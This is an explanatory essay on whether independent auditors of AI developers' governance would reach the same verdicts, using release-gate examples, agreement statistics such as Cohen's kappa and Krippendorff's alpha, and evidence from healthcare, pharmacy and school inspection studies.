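# Would Different Auditors Reach the Same Verdict on an AI System's Governance?

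## What it means for two auditors to agree

A governance audit is an outside assessment of how an organisation manages risk. The auditor compares the organisation's policies, division of responsibilities, records and decisions with a set of written requirements, called the audit criteria. A technical test of an AI model might check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, while a governance audit of the company that built it examines who there would see the test result, what that person could do about it, and whether anyone did it.

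Manufacturers, food producers and hospitals have been audited this way for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A standard is a published set of requirements. The best known come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and include ISO 9001 for managing quality and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. To show that it meets a standard, a company hires a certification body, an organisation that audits others and issues certificates. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certification body is itself competent and impartial, though in US healthcare the word means the approval of the hospital. For AI, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the impartiality rules that certification bodies must follow. A nonconformity is an auditor's record of a failure to meet a requirement, and is usually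 graded major or minor.

These audits have mostly been voluntary for AI developers, but in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above a set threshold of computing power must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law.

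Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which two competent auditors, sent to the same developer, would write the same report. *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016), a study of hospital inspection in England, defines it as different inspectors reaching the same conclusions from the same evidence. But auditors often have different evidence, which is only one of the reasons they can reach different verdicts.

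### Where two auditors can part

An auditor might ask whether a company has a working process for stopping an unsafe release, which people in the industry call a release gate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a requirement of this sort. A large developer must publish, and comply with, a framework that describes how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy".

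Suppose two competent auditors review the same AI developer. Its written procedure requires safety staff to test every new model and a named executive to read the results and sign before the model is released. The company released six models last year. In five of the files, the signature is dated before the launch. In the sixth, it is dated two days after, although a message thread shows the executive discussing the test results the evening before the launch. She has never refused a release.

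**Scope.** The six releases are the ones the company announced. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how audits of the leading developers should work, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that such a company rarely runs a single model. It also has internal research models, preview builds for partners and versions tuned for particular customers, and an audit of the best-behaved model can mislead about the rest. They call this portfolio blindness. One auditor might examine only the six releases, while another might add a research model that the company's engineers have used for four months and that never went through the gate. The law does not fully settle which auditor is right, because it covers models that a developer uses "extensively internally" and the Illinois General Assembly did not define "extensively". Auditors could also miss risky changes that don't look like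 releases, since switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter can alter what a system does while the model stays the same.

Budget also determines an audit's scope, so auditors with very different budgets are in effect assessing different things. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, an audit takes a few weeks or months, concerns one system and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level takes months at least, covers company practices more broadly and might cost $1 million or more.

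**Records and interviewees.** *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 kinds of source a reviewer could use, in four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include approval emails and request tickets. Operational sources, which are closer to daily work, include staff interviews, meetings the reviewer sits in on, and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs and evaluation results. An auditor who uses only structural sources will learn that the release gate exists on paper, but little about whether anyone uses it.

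Interviews also add variation. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back because they fear retaliation or worry about their confidentiality agreements, so what an auditor hears depends partly on whom she interviews and whether they trust her. Some variation is due to chance. If each auditor draws two of the six release files at random, each has a one-in-three chance of drawing the file with the late signature. The chance that exactly one of them draws it is 4 in 9, so even two auditors with identical judgement would see different evidence about that signature almost half the time.

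Two auditors can find the same evidence and still disagree about what the criterion requires. Suppose both find the late signature. One reads "working process" as meaning that the test results reached someone with authority before launch, and the message thread satisfies her. The other reads it as meaning that the company follows its own procedure, which forbids release without a signature. A third plausible reading is that the gate has not been shown to work until it has stopped a release.

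Vague criteria leave room for all of these. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria existed for auditing frontier AI. Companies' own commitments can be vague too. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause under which Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and it is hard to see what would count as breaking it.

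They describe three ways to turn a commitment into something a reviewer can judge. The reviewer can grade the commitment as it stands, which takes little work but leaves the result "highly open to interpretation". The company can break the commitment down beforehand into controls, which are small items that can each be marked yes or no ("the executive signs before launch"). Or the company can describe five levels of maturity for each process, from reactive to optimised, and set a target, often the third level. Controls ought to bring two auditors closer together, since they leave less to interpret. But somebody has to write the controls, and if each auditor works from a different list, the disagreement moves to which controls belong on it.

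**Severity.** Both auditors may now agree that the late signature is a nonconformity and still grade it differently. One may consider it a clerical slip, since the executive knew the results in time. The other may consider it about as serious as a gate failure can be, because the company launched a model while the gate was formally shut. The Illinois law requires a similar judgement, because the report must describe "material deviations", another undefined term. Hospital inspectors also disagree about severity. One interviewee told Boyd and colleagues about an argument over a department that had three "never events" (errors serious enough that they should never happen) in six months. One colleague could not see how anyone could call the department good, while another wanted to commend it because he thought its measures to prevent a repeat were the best he had ever seen.

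**Combining findings into a verdict.** Auditors who agree on every finding can still reach different verdicts. For example, two auditors may agree that a company meets nine of ten controls. The company fails if the rule requires all ten, but it has probably "substantially complied" if the auditor may weigh the controls as a whole. Auditors also sometimes reach the same verdict for different reasons, which a comparison of verdicts alone will not reveal. One may fail a company for the late signature, and another may fail it for the research model that bypassed the gate.

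In practice, several people often help combine the findings into a verdict. In the inspections that Boyd and colleagues observed, inspectors mostly gathered evidence alone or in pairs and settled ratings in group discussion. Each sub-team's leader then drafted part of the report. The overall team leader and a national panel reviewed the ratings and sometimes changed them, so the published verdict was not the judgment of any single inspector.

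Small chances of disagreement at each step add up. If two auditors had a 90% chance of making the same choice at each of these five steps, independently of the other steps, they would make all five choices the same way in only 59% of audits. They might still reach the same verdict in many of the others.

### The same file or the same company

An experimenter can give both auditors the same folder, containing the six release files, the written procedure and the message thread, and ask each for a verdict. This measures agreement on identical evidence. The auditors don't choose the scope or the records, so any difference must come from how they read the criterion, graded the failure and combined what they found. Alternatively, the experimenter can send each auditor to the company separately and let them choose the scope and records themselves. This tests all five steps and is much closer to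 what a regulator or a customer needs to know, because nobody who hires an auditor supplies a ready-made folder.

Two auditors may agree more in the field than on a shared folder, because a written case leaves out details they could ask about on site. An auditor who is puzzled by a late signature in a folder has to guess what happened. On site, both auditors can ask the executive and may converge on an answer that the folder did not contain. Agreement on a folder is still often a fair guess at the upper limit for agreement in the field, because gathering evidence separately can add disagreement.

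The auditors must also work separately. If they discuss the case before giving their verdicts, their agreement partly reflects who persuaded whom. Discussion may well improve the final verdict, and many audit teams rely on it, but the agreement it produces is weak evidence of what a separate team would have concluded. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to track inter-rater reliability, meaning agreement on the same evidence, as one measure of the quality of frontier AI audits.

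### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two assessors give the same verdict. With more than two assessors, researchers usually take the average over all possible pairs. Its weakness appears as soon as one verdict is much more common than the other. Imagine two auditors who each judge the release gates of the same 100 companies:

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
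|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A passes** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **Auditor A fails** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 86 of the 100 companies. Both pass 83 and both fail 3. This 86% agreement is only four percentage points above the 82% expected by chance. Each auditor passes 90% of companies, so if they chose independently at random, both would pass a company in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both would fail it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

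Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, expresses the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was available above chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two auditors, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

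The figure is low because the two auditors mostly fail different companies. Auditor A fails ten companies, and Auditor B fails only three of those ten. If Auditor B had picked its failures at random, we would expect it to fail one of them. So a company that failed under one of these auditors would have a 70% chance of passing under the other, which matters a good deal if companies choose their own auditors.

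One criticism of kappa is that its value depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If each auditor had passed 50 companies and failed 50, and they had still agreed on 86 of the 100, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect starts to appear once the more common category makes up more than about 60% of cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* raises the more basic objection that kappa's correction for chance wrongly treats assessors as if they were always guessing. Two skilled assessors may pass most cases because most cases really are fine, and the correction doesn't account for this.

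One alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate falls when most verdicts are the same. The two measures can give very different scores for the same ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of raters scored 0 on kappa and 0.858 on AC1. For the 100 companies above, chance agreement under AC1 is 18%, which gives a score of 0.83, compared with a kappa of 0.22.

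Both figures are calculated correctly. AC1 stays close to percent agreement, which mostly reflects the many easy passes. Kappa drops because the auditors rarely pick out the same failures. When an audit is meant to find the few companies whose release gate does not work, kappa is the better warning. It is safest to print the whole table, though, because a count such as "three of ten" does not depend on a theory of how auditors guess.

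Two further measures turn up often in research on inspection. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle any number of assessors and missing verdicts. It also works for ordered grades, where a split between "minor" and "major" can count for less than a split between "no fault" and "major". Boyd and colleagues chose it for reasons like these. With two auditors and two possible verdicts, alpha is close to kappa, and for the 100 companies it is 0.23.

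The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as a mark out of 100 for each company's release gate. It is the share of the total variance in the marks that comes from real differences between companies. Suppose the variance between companies is 60, the variance from some auditors marking harder than others is 10, and the unexplained remainder is 30. The intraclass correlation is then 60 / 100, or 0.6. A second version of the measure leaves out general differences in stringency and reflects only whether auditors rank the companies alike. On the same marks it gives 60 / 90, or 0.67. The second version may be enough for a league table but not for a pass mark, because a harsh auditor and a lenient one can rank companies identically and still disagree about which of them pass.

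Published studies tend to attach verbal labels to kappa values, and these labels get more weight than they deserve. In the scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Another well-known scale, from Joseph Fleiss, labels anything below 0.40 "poor", so the agreement between the two auditors above is fair on one scale and poor on the other. A single company can also change the label. If the auditors had agreed on two failures instead of three, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have been 0.11 and the Landis and Koch label "slight".

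Sampling error also makes that kappa of 0.22 imprecise. Even with 100 companies, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.50, or from no better than chance to what Landis and Koch call "moderate". A study of frontier AI audits would have far fewer companies to draw on, since Homewood and colleagues counted only 12 that had published a frontier safety framework by May 2025. That is too few to produce a precise kappa for a company-wide verdict, though a study could estimate agreement more precisely by comparing verdicts on many separate requirements within each company.

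### Agreeing and being right

All of these measures compare one assessor with another. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses the usual terms, reliability for agreement between two raters and validity for agreement between a rater and a gold standard, which is a trusted source of the right answer. Reliability can be high when validity is low. In the example of the executive who signed late, both auditors might accept the message thread as proof that the gate worked, and so agree perfectly. But if the chief executive had told her a week earlier that the launch date would not move whatever the tests showed, and nobody mentioned this to either auditor, then the company had no working process for stopping a release and both verdicts are wrong.

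Homewood and colleagues call it a false positive when a reviewer finds a company compliant and it is not. They also note that audit firms want to keep large clients, which would push separate auditors towards this same error. *Who Audits Whom* describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Auditors who have the same training and rely on documents chosen by the same company are in a similar position, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

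A verdict can also be correct but cover less than its readers assume. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk. Ten auditors might correctly agree that a company follows a weak procedure exactly. Choosing a measure that bears on safety is also hard in technical testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

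If a criterion has one right answer and two auditors disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement therefore sets a minimum for how often auditors err, but their agreement does not set a maximum. Finding a maximum would require a gold standard, and it is not obvious what that could be for a release gate. The release of an unsafe model would show that the gate failed, but a year without incidents does not show that it worked, because there may have been no unsafe models to stop.

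## Studies that give many inspectors the same written case

In 2014 Boyd and colleagues gave hospital inspectors in England something close to the shared folder. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care there, was piloting a new kind of inspection. Teams of CQC staff, clinicians, hospital managers and members of the public rated each service in five domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. The four possible ratings were outstanding, good, requires improvement and inadequate.

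The researchers surveyed people who had just inspected 19 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, and asked them to judge ten vignettes. Each vignette was a short edited extract from an earlier CQC report. The inspector read it alone, then chose the domain it belonged to and the rating it deserved. About 65% of those surveyed finished all ten, which produced 286 sets of answers. The researchers also used the answers to simulate groups of inspectors, taking the majority vote as the group's verdict. Krippendorff's alpha for the two tasks was:

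| | Individual inspectors | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the rating** | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **Choosing the domain** | 0.34 | 0.55 |

These figures are rough because there were only ten vignettes. For groups of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.95 for ratings and from 0.33 to 0.75 for domains. Still, inspectors agreed fairly well on how good the care was but rather poorly on which domain it came under.

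The second problem, deciding which category a finding belongs to, can change a verdict. One CQC team leader told the researchers that ratings had changed "quite dramatically" while the team was drafting its report, because people were still arguing about which domain a finding belonged to. Another inspector gave the example of a hospital without translation services, which makes care less safe but is also a failure to respond to patients' needs. Similarly, an auditor of an AI company could record the late signature on the release file under release approval, record-keeping or the responsibilities of senior management. Her choice could affect the final verdict if it depends on how many requirements the company fails.

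Agreement also varied widely between vignettes, which the averages don't show. On one, 93% of inspectors chose "good". On another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good", so two inspectors picked at random would have agreed about half the time. The alpha for ratings can still be high because the vignettes covered a range of rating levels and because alpha gives little weight to one-step disagreements. Nearly all the ratings of each vignette fell into one category or two neighbouring ones. That is reassuring if the ratings contribute to a general picture of a hospital, but much less so if a pass mark lies between the two categories.

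Group voting makes verdicts more consistent when most inspectors lean the same way, because the group can outvote one member's mistake. If 80% of inspectors would call a service good, two inspectors agree 68% of the time, while two groups of five, each deciding by majority vote, agree 89% of the time. But voting can't settle how to read a criterion that inspectors interpret in two ways. On the vignette that split 51% to 48%, two groups of five would agree only about half the time, the same as two individuals.

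A typical hospital inspection produces 40 ratings, which the CQC combines into higher-level ratings. Boyd and colleagues point out that one or two of the 40 may be questionable even when reliability is very high. They say the rule for combining ratings should therefore not be sensitive to a few changes, but that the CQC's rule arguably was.

### Why inspectors differed

Boyd and colleagues found little difference between how doctors, nurses and professional inspectors judged the vignettes. Profession had a statistically significant effect on the choice of domain in only three of the ten, and in no consistent direction. In one of the three, CQC staff were more likely to choose responsiveness, and doctors safety. The researchers' models also included seniority, inspection experience and other characteristics, but a rough measure of the variation they explained never exceeded 0.14 for domains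 or 0.30 for ratings. Changing the mix of professions in the simulated groups also made almost no difference.

An inspector's ratings of other vignettes were the most frequent predictor of their rating, reaching significance in five of the ten vignettes. This suggests that some inspectors tend to mark higher or lower than others, though it too explained only a small part of the variation. Expertise did not guarantee agreement. Inspectors who had been assigned to end-of-life care agreed little among themselves on a vignette from that field.

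Researchers have run similar experiments on financial auditors for decades. The cases concern internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent error and fraud, such as having one person approve a payment and another make it. *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton, 1974) examined how consistently auditors judged such controls. A typical case in this line of research describes which controls a payroll system has and which it lacks, and the experimenter varies these from case to case. Repeating a case also shows whether an auditor judges it the same way each time.

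*Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* applied the method to a simple computerised accounting system. Auditors within each group largely agreed, but the specialists' judgments differed significantly from the non-specialists'. So background can matter more in technical work than it did among the hospital inspectors, and an AI developer that hires an accounting firm might get a different verdict from one that hires a firm of security engineers. But payroll controls are easier to agree on than the vaguer question of whether a safety team has enough authority to stop a launch, because each control is present or absent and accountants have long shared an idea of what such controls are for.

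In the hospital study, leadership was the domain closest to that question, and inspectors had the most prominent difficulties there. A medical director who served on one team called it the hardest to rate, because there was "very little quantitative data" and the judgment rested largely on what people told the inspectors at one point in time. The director was also unsure whether the rating covered the leadership of a ward, a service or the whole system. Another medical director, who chaired a team, thought it would look absurd to call a hospital well led if it scored badly on everything else. An inspector who reasons this way derives the leadership rating from the other four domains instead of judging leadership separately. These remarks come from interviews and survey comments and don't measure how much less inspectors agreed about leadership, but the causes they describe (few numbers, reliance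 on interviews and uncertainty about what is being rated) would all be present in an audit of an AI company's governance.

Inspectors also disagreed about whether to judge an organisation as it stood or by where it was heading. CQC policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors raised a borderline rating when new managers seemed to be dealing with old problems, because they thought a harsh rating would be counterproductive. *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments* (Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2014) found the same disagreement among Dutch nursing home inspectors who were asked to explain their differences. Some saw a visit as a snapshot and others as one moment in a long development. Some never gave the best grade, "no risk", on principle. Others avoided the worst, "very high risk", to build up credit with the institution, and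 some occasionally wrote no report at all so that a home could improve on its own. These differences came from different ideas of what a grade is for, not from misreading the evidence.

### Cases that are hard to tell apart

The Dutch Healthcare Inspectorate mostly visits nursing homes whose figures already suggest a problem, so its inspectors have to distinguish between homes that are all somewhat worrying. Tuijn and colleagues wrote cases that required the same kind of distinction. Three former inspectors first rated every case to supply a reference answer, and all the cases belonged to the two middle grades of a four-grade scale, "slight risk" and "high risk". Half the cases concerned pressure ulcers (bedsores) and half the professionalism of the staff. The researchers randomly assigned 25 inspectors to judge 16 cases with either the existing assessment form or a revised one, and 24 completed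 the task.

With the existing form, the reliability of a single inspector's judgment was 0.47 for professionalism and 0.35 for pressure ulcers. These figures are a form of intraclass correlation, so 0.35 means that only about a third of the variation in grades came from real differences between the cases. The English figure of 0.79 is a different statistic, but part of the gap surely comes from the choice of cases. It is easier to agree that an outstanding ward is better than an inadequate one than to agree on how two mediocre nursing homes compare. A regulator that audits a handful of large AI developers with broadly similar written policies would probably face a task closer to the Dutch one.

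The lower figure for pressure ulcers is surprising, because the inspectors considered that criterion the more concrete of the two. One case, a 25-bed home called The Sparrow, helps to explain it. The home has no protocol for pressure ulcers, although it has general instructions and says a digital protocol is on the way. It does not record early signs of ulcers or train staff on the subject. Two of the four files examined contain agreements about treatment, which staff do not always carry out.

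The form lists eight "aspects of risk" that an inspector can tick, and four or more ticks point to "very high risk". One inspector could tick four, for the missing protocol, the unrecorded early signs, the lack of training and the broken agreements. A more lenient inspector could accept the general instructions as a protocol and tick fewer. The reference answer was "high risk". The form also allows "other arguments" for any grade, so neither inspector would be breaking its rules.

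Tuijn and colleagues then held a meeting at which 15 inspectors arranged sets of four cases in order of severity, moving a case only when everybody agreed. Afterwards the same inspectors judged 16 new but similar cases alone. Reliability was now 0.59 for professionalism and 0.54 for pressure ulcers. This part of the study had no randomised comparison, and the inspectors who chose to attend may have been keener than the others, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement.

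The inspectors' average grade for professionalism also moved, from about a quarter of a step more lenient than the reference answer before the meeting to 0.85 of a step stricter afterwards. The study's measure of validity still improved, from 0.34 to 0.48. It is the share of the variation in the gap between inspectors' grades and the reference that came from differences between the cases, so a shift shared by all inspectors does not lower it. The shift would still matter to an organisation near a pass mark, because its inspectors would agree with one another more but be further from the reference on average.

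Adding inspectors also improves reliability, though each additional inspector helps less. Based on the variances that Tuijn and colleagues report, the reliability of an averaged judgment on professionalism would rise from 0.47 with one inspector to 0.64 with two, 0.72 with three and 0.81 with five. Three inspectors who had attended the meeting would also reach 0.81. These calculations assume that inspectors do not talk to each other while judging. The researchers expected reliability to rise further if inspectors discussed the case, as they would on a real visit.

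### Looser and tighter criteria

More detailed criteria should reduce disagreement between inspectors, but may not eliminate it. Tuijn, Robben and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands*, compared a lightly structured form with a highly structured one. With the lightly structured form, inspectors raised very different topics on their visits and did not always discuss indicators that pointed to a risk. The meaning of a given judgment varied with both forms. An earlier Dutch study, which Boyd and colleagues summarise, found significant differences between nursing home inspectors on 14 of 25 criteria.

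The revised form in the 2014 experiment, meant to improve on the old one, described each aspect of risk in positive terms and required inspectors to tick the aspects before grading. Reliability hardly changed, at 0.48 for professionalism and 0.40 for pressure ulcers, but for professionalism two changes offset each other. Inspectors ranked the cases more alike, and reliability calculated without general strictness rose from 0.51 with the old form to 0.65 with the new one. But the variance due to some inspectors being stricter than others nearly tripled, from 0.08 to 0.22. Tuijn and colleagues suspect that this happened because nobody had trained the inspectors to use the new form. Only nine people used it, so the result may also depend partly on which inspectors they were.

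In England, the pilot that Boyd and colleagues studied had moved away from detailed checklists towards expert judgment within broad standards. Inspectors improvised tests, such as whether they would travel 100 miles to use an "outstanding" service. The CQC has since changed course twice. In July 2022, its *Our new single assessment framework* (2022) announced one framework for every kind of provider, from hospitals to care homes. The framework kept the five domains, now called key questions, and replaced the inspectors' lists of enquiries with 34 "quality statements". According to a review for the regulator, CQC (2024), staff understood consistent judgments to be one of the framework's aims. The CQC was also reorganising its staff and building a new IT system in the same period. By October 2024, its board had commissioned the review to recommend solutions to its problems.

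The CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation* (March 2026) set out a partial return to the older approach. The CQC will bring back separate frameworks for each sector and written descriptions of what care looks like at each of the four ratings. Inspectors will use "structured professional judgement" to rate each key question directly instead of adding up scores. Respondents asked for training and calibration to go with this, and the CQC promised detailed guidance, better training and stronger quality checks.

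The new method is not yet in general use. Wired-Gov's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026) gave a timetable of pilots from June to October and a final evaluation in November. In August, CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* acknowledged that providers had experienced "inconsistency in regulatory processes". An NHS Alliance survey, which TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (2026) summarised in November, found that trust leaders still faced many of the problems reviewers had described in 2024, though some said that reports had improved and local relationships were steadier.

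The alphas from 2014 therefore come from a pilot that the CQC has since replaced, and they don't measure how reliable its ratings are today. The method would still suit the new framework well. The CQC could give the same ten extracts to a few hundred inspectors before and after training them on the new descriptions, and see whether splits like 51% to 48% become rarer.

### What a written case leaves out

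A vignette, like the shared folder, gives inspectors the evidence, so it tests only how they read the criterion and grade the failure. In the English study, the extracts came from published reports, so an earlier inspector had already found the facts, decided that they mattered and put them into the regulator's language. The Dutch researchers removed more ambiguity by rewriting any case on which their three former inspectors disagreed until all three agreed.

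Vignettes might instead understate agreement. Inspectors reading them cannot ask questions or consult colleagues as they would on site, and each extract contained only a small part of what a team would see over several days. Averaging over many extracts might cancel some of the noise. When Boyd and colleagues averaged each inspector's ratings across all ten vignettes, percent agreement was ten percentage points higher than for single vignettes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

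Evidence from real inspections suggests that the missing step adds more disagreement than these advantages remove. *How hospital survey teams function* (Boyd, Ross and colleagues, 2018) describes teams of 30 to 50 people, most of whom had never met, who visited for two to four days. Each sub-team chose its own lines of enquiry from a longer list, and individuals or pairs then decided whom to interview and which records to read. Some inspectors skipped the meetings for comparing findings so they could collect more data. Lay members who had talked to patients sometimes felt that little of what they heard reached the report. Some report writers worried about ratings that had no documented evidence behind them.

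One hospital employee complained that a report had repeated staff claims about lacking access to training without anyone checking them against the training records. A second team might have checked the records and written a different report. An inspector who reads the first team's version as a vignette has no records to check and can only judge how serious the lack of training is.

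## Studies that send two inspectors to the same site

In a paired inspection, unlike a vignette study, inspectors gather the evidence themselves. Two inspectors, or two teams, visit the same site and record their verdicts before they compare notes. Few regulators have tried this. Benecke (2014), in *Improving Inter-Assessor Reliability for Health Service Accreditation*, cites a 2007 review which concluded that researchers had yet to test agreement between surveyors, the inspectors who assess hospitals for accreditation. John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, gave two reasons why paired inspections are rare: regulators fear that proof of inconsistency would help defence lawyers, and double inspections are expensive, hard to organise and intrusive for the site.

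### One critical item

Uganda's National Drug Authority inspects and certifies the pharmacies in public health centres. Its inspectors score 67 measures, of which 10 are critical, 20 major and 37 minor. To earn a certificate, a pharmacy must pass every critical measure and more than half of the major ones. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures in inspection* (Sekayombya, Nahamya and colleagues, 2019) reports a study that sent one central inspector and one district inspector to each of eight health centres. A very experienced central inspector joined every visit and made his own assessment, which served as the reference answer.

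Median agreement between the two inspectors across the 67 measures was 71%. It was 73% for measures the researchers classed as objective and 56% for those that required personal judgment. Critical measures were the least likely to reach 75% agreement, the researchers' threshold for adequate. Only 2 of the 10 did, compared with 13 of the 20 major ones.

The reference inspector would have certified one of the eight pharmacies. The central inspectors made the same decision as he did at all eight, but the district inspectors did so at only three. The district inspectors rejected the pharmacy he passed and passed four of the seven he rejected. At each of those four, the district inspector differed from him on a single critical measure, which concerned the premises, so an inspector could agree with him on nine of the ten critical measures and still reach the opposite verdict. The central and district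 inspectors therefore also agreed at only three pharmacies, which gives a kappa of −0.25, or less agreement than chance would produce.

When one critical failure fails the whole site, a single mistake by an inspector can change the verdict. Suppose a pharmacy meets all ten critical measures, and each inspector independently fails any one of them by mistake 5% of the time. The two inspectors will agree on about 90% of the critical measures, but each will certify the pharmacy only 60% of the time, and they will reach the same decision in only 52% of cases. If a standard for AI developers made the executive's signature a critical item, the verdict on the company with one late signature would depend entirely on how the auditor read that item.

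The same rule can also hide disagreement, because two inspectors can reject a pharmacy over different measures. The central inspectors agreed with the reference inspector on a median of 69% of assessments of the critical measures, but agreed with all of his decisions.

Sekayombya and colleagues suspect that the district inspectors were more lenient because they knew the health centres had little money to fix problems. The researchers treat the reference inspector's answers as correct, but he belonged to the central staff, so his perfect agreement with his central colleagues may partly reflect shared habits.

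### Exact scores and near misses

In *High and Intensive Care in Psychiatry* (van Melle, Voskes and colleagues, 2018), pairs of auditors visited 37 psychiatric wards in the Netherlands to score how fully each had adopted High and Intensive Care, a way of running acute wards that aims to reduce seclusion and other coercion. At each ward, the pair watched a staff meeting, interviewed staff and one patient, and checked health records. Each auditor then scored the ward alone, mostly on a scale from 1 (not implemented) to 5 (fully implemented).

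Exact agreement fell below 75% on 52 of the 65 items and sub-items. If a one-point difference counts as agreement, only 12 of the items on the longer scale fell below 75%. The items behaved quite differently:

| Item | Same score | Same score or one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of nurses, evening shift** | 80% | 94% |
| **Healing environment** | 57% | 86% |
| **Care meeting at admission** | 49% | 77% |
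| **Evaluation of coercion** | 46% | 57% |
| **Physical screening at admission** | 29% | 80% |
| **Electronic health record** | 29% | 63% |

The second column is a lenient test, because two auditors who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time. The gap between the columns is more informative, because it shows the share of pairs that were exactly one point apart. On physical screening, that share was about half, which suggests that the auditors understood the item in roughly the same way but set different thresholds for each score. On evaluation of coercion, only 11% of the pairs were one point apart and 43% were further apart, which looks more like a disagreement about what the question meant.

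Van Melle and colleagues thought the wording of the low-scoring items had made them hard for auditors to understand and left their purpose unclear. They split the item on evaluating coercion into two, one about whether the team reviews an incident to change its future practice and one about whether staff review it with the patient and relatives. They also dropped an item about a safety agreement with partner organisations, on which only 57% of paired scores were within one point of each other.

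A later version of the scale, for forensic psychiatry wards, has separate items for the team's review of coercion and the review with the patient. Gerritsen, Widdershoven and colleagues (2022), in *The Forensic High and Intensive Care Monitor*, tested it on 15 wards. Pairs of auditors gave the team's review the same score on 67% of wards, but the review with the patient on only 27%. Separating the items may have fixed the problem for the team's review only, although the auditors and wards differed from those in the earlier study and a single ward changes each percentage by almost seven points. Across the whole scale, 42 of 69 items and sub-items reached 75% agreement, counting one-point differences on the five-point items as agreement. Gerritsen and colleagues again found that the wording of items with weak agreement was mostly unclear or not specific enough.

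Van Melle and colleagues suggest that total scores could one day decide which wards get a certificate. One-point differences on single items would partly cancel out in a total, but the effect of an auditor's general strictness would not.

### Keeping the inspectors apart

The Dutch auditors attended the same interviews, so their disagreements came mostly from how they read the evidence. Two other studies tried to have each team inspect separately. In the first, Greenfield, Pawsey and colleagues (2013), in *Researching the reliability of accreditation survey teams*, had two teams assess a large Australian teaching hospital at the same time. The teams' ratings and recommendations agreed closely, but the teams had discussed the evidence and the meaning of the standards, although they had agreed not to. Late changes of personnel and a breakdown in working relationships caused further problems.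 An earlier progress report on the research, *Researching Accreditation*, had described surveyors and survey teams as reliable on initial assessments, but this study is weak support for that claim because it covered only one hospital and the two teams conferred.

In 2015 and 2016, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, ran a larger test of its short inspections, which are one-day visits to schools it had previously rated good. The inspector either confirms that the school is still good or converts the visit into a full inspection. The visit is converted if the school may now be outstanding or if there is not enough evidence that it is still good.

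In seven pilots, Ofsted found that inspectors often talked to each other, and in one very small school they kept bumping into each other. It therefore excluded small schools and gave the two inspectors different roles. The lead inspector ran the real inspection, while the second followed separate lines of enquiry and gave way whenever both wanted to see the same lesson or person. Both attended the opening meeting with the headteacher, where only the lead inspector asked questions, and then worked apart until both had emailed their decisions.

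Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) reports results for 24 schools. The inspectors agreed at 22 of them (92%), and weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.795. Ofsted had wanted about 80 schools. It arranged 54 visits but lost 28 because headteachers opted out, regional offices cancelled or the schools turned out to be too large. It then excluded one school where the inspectors had not worked independently and another where a possible safeguarding problem ended the test early.

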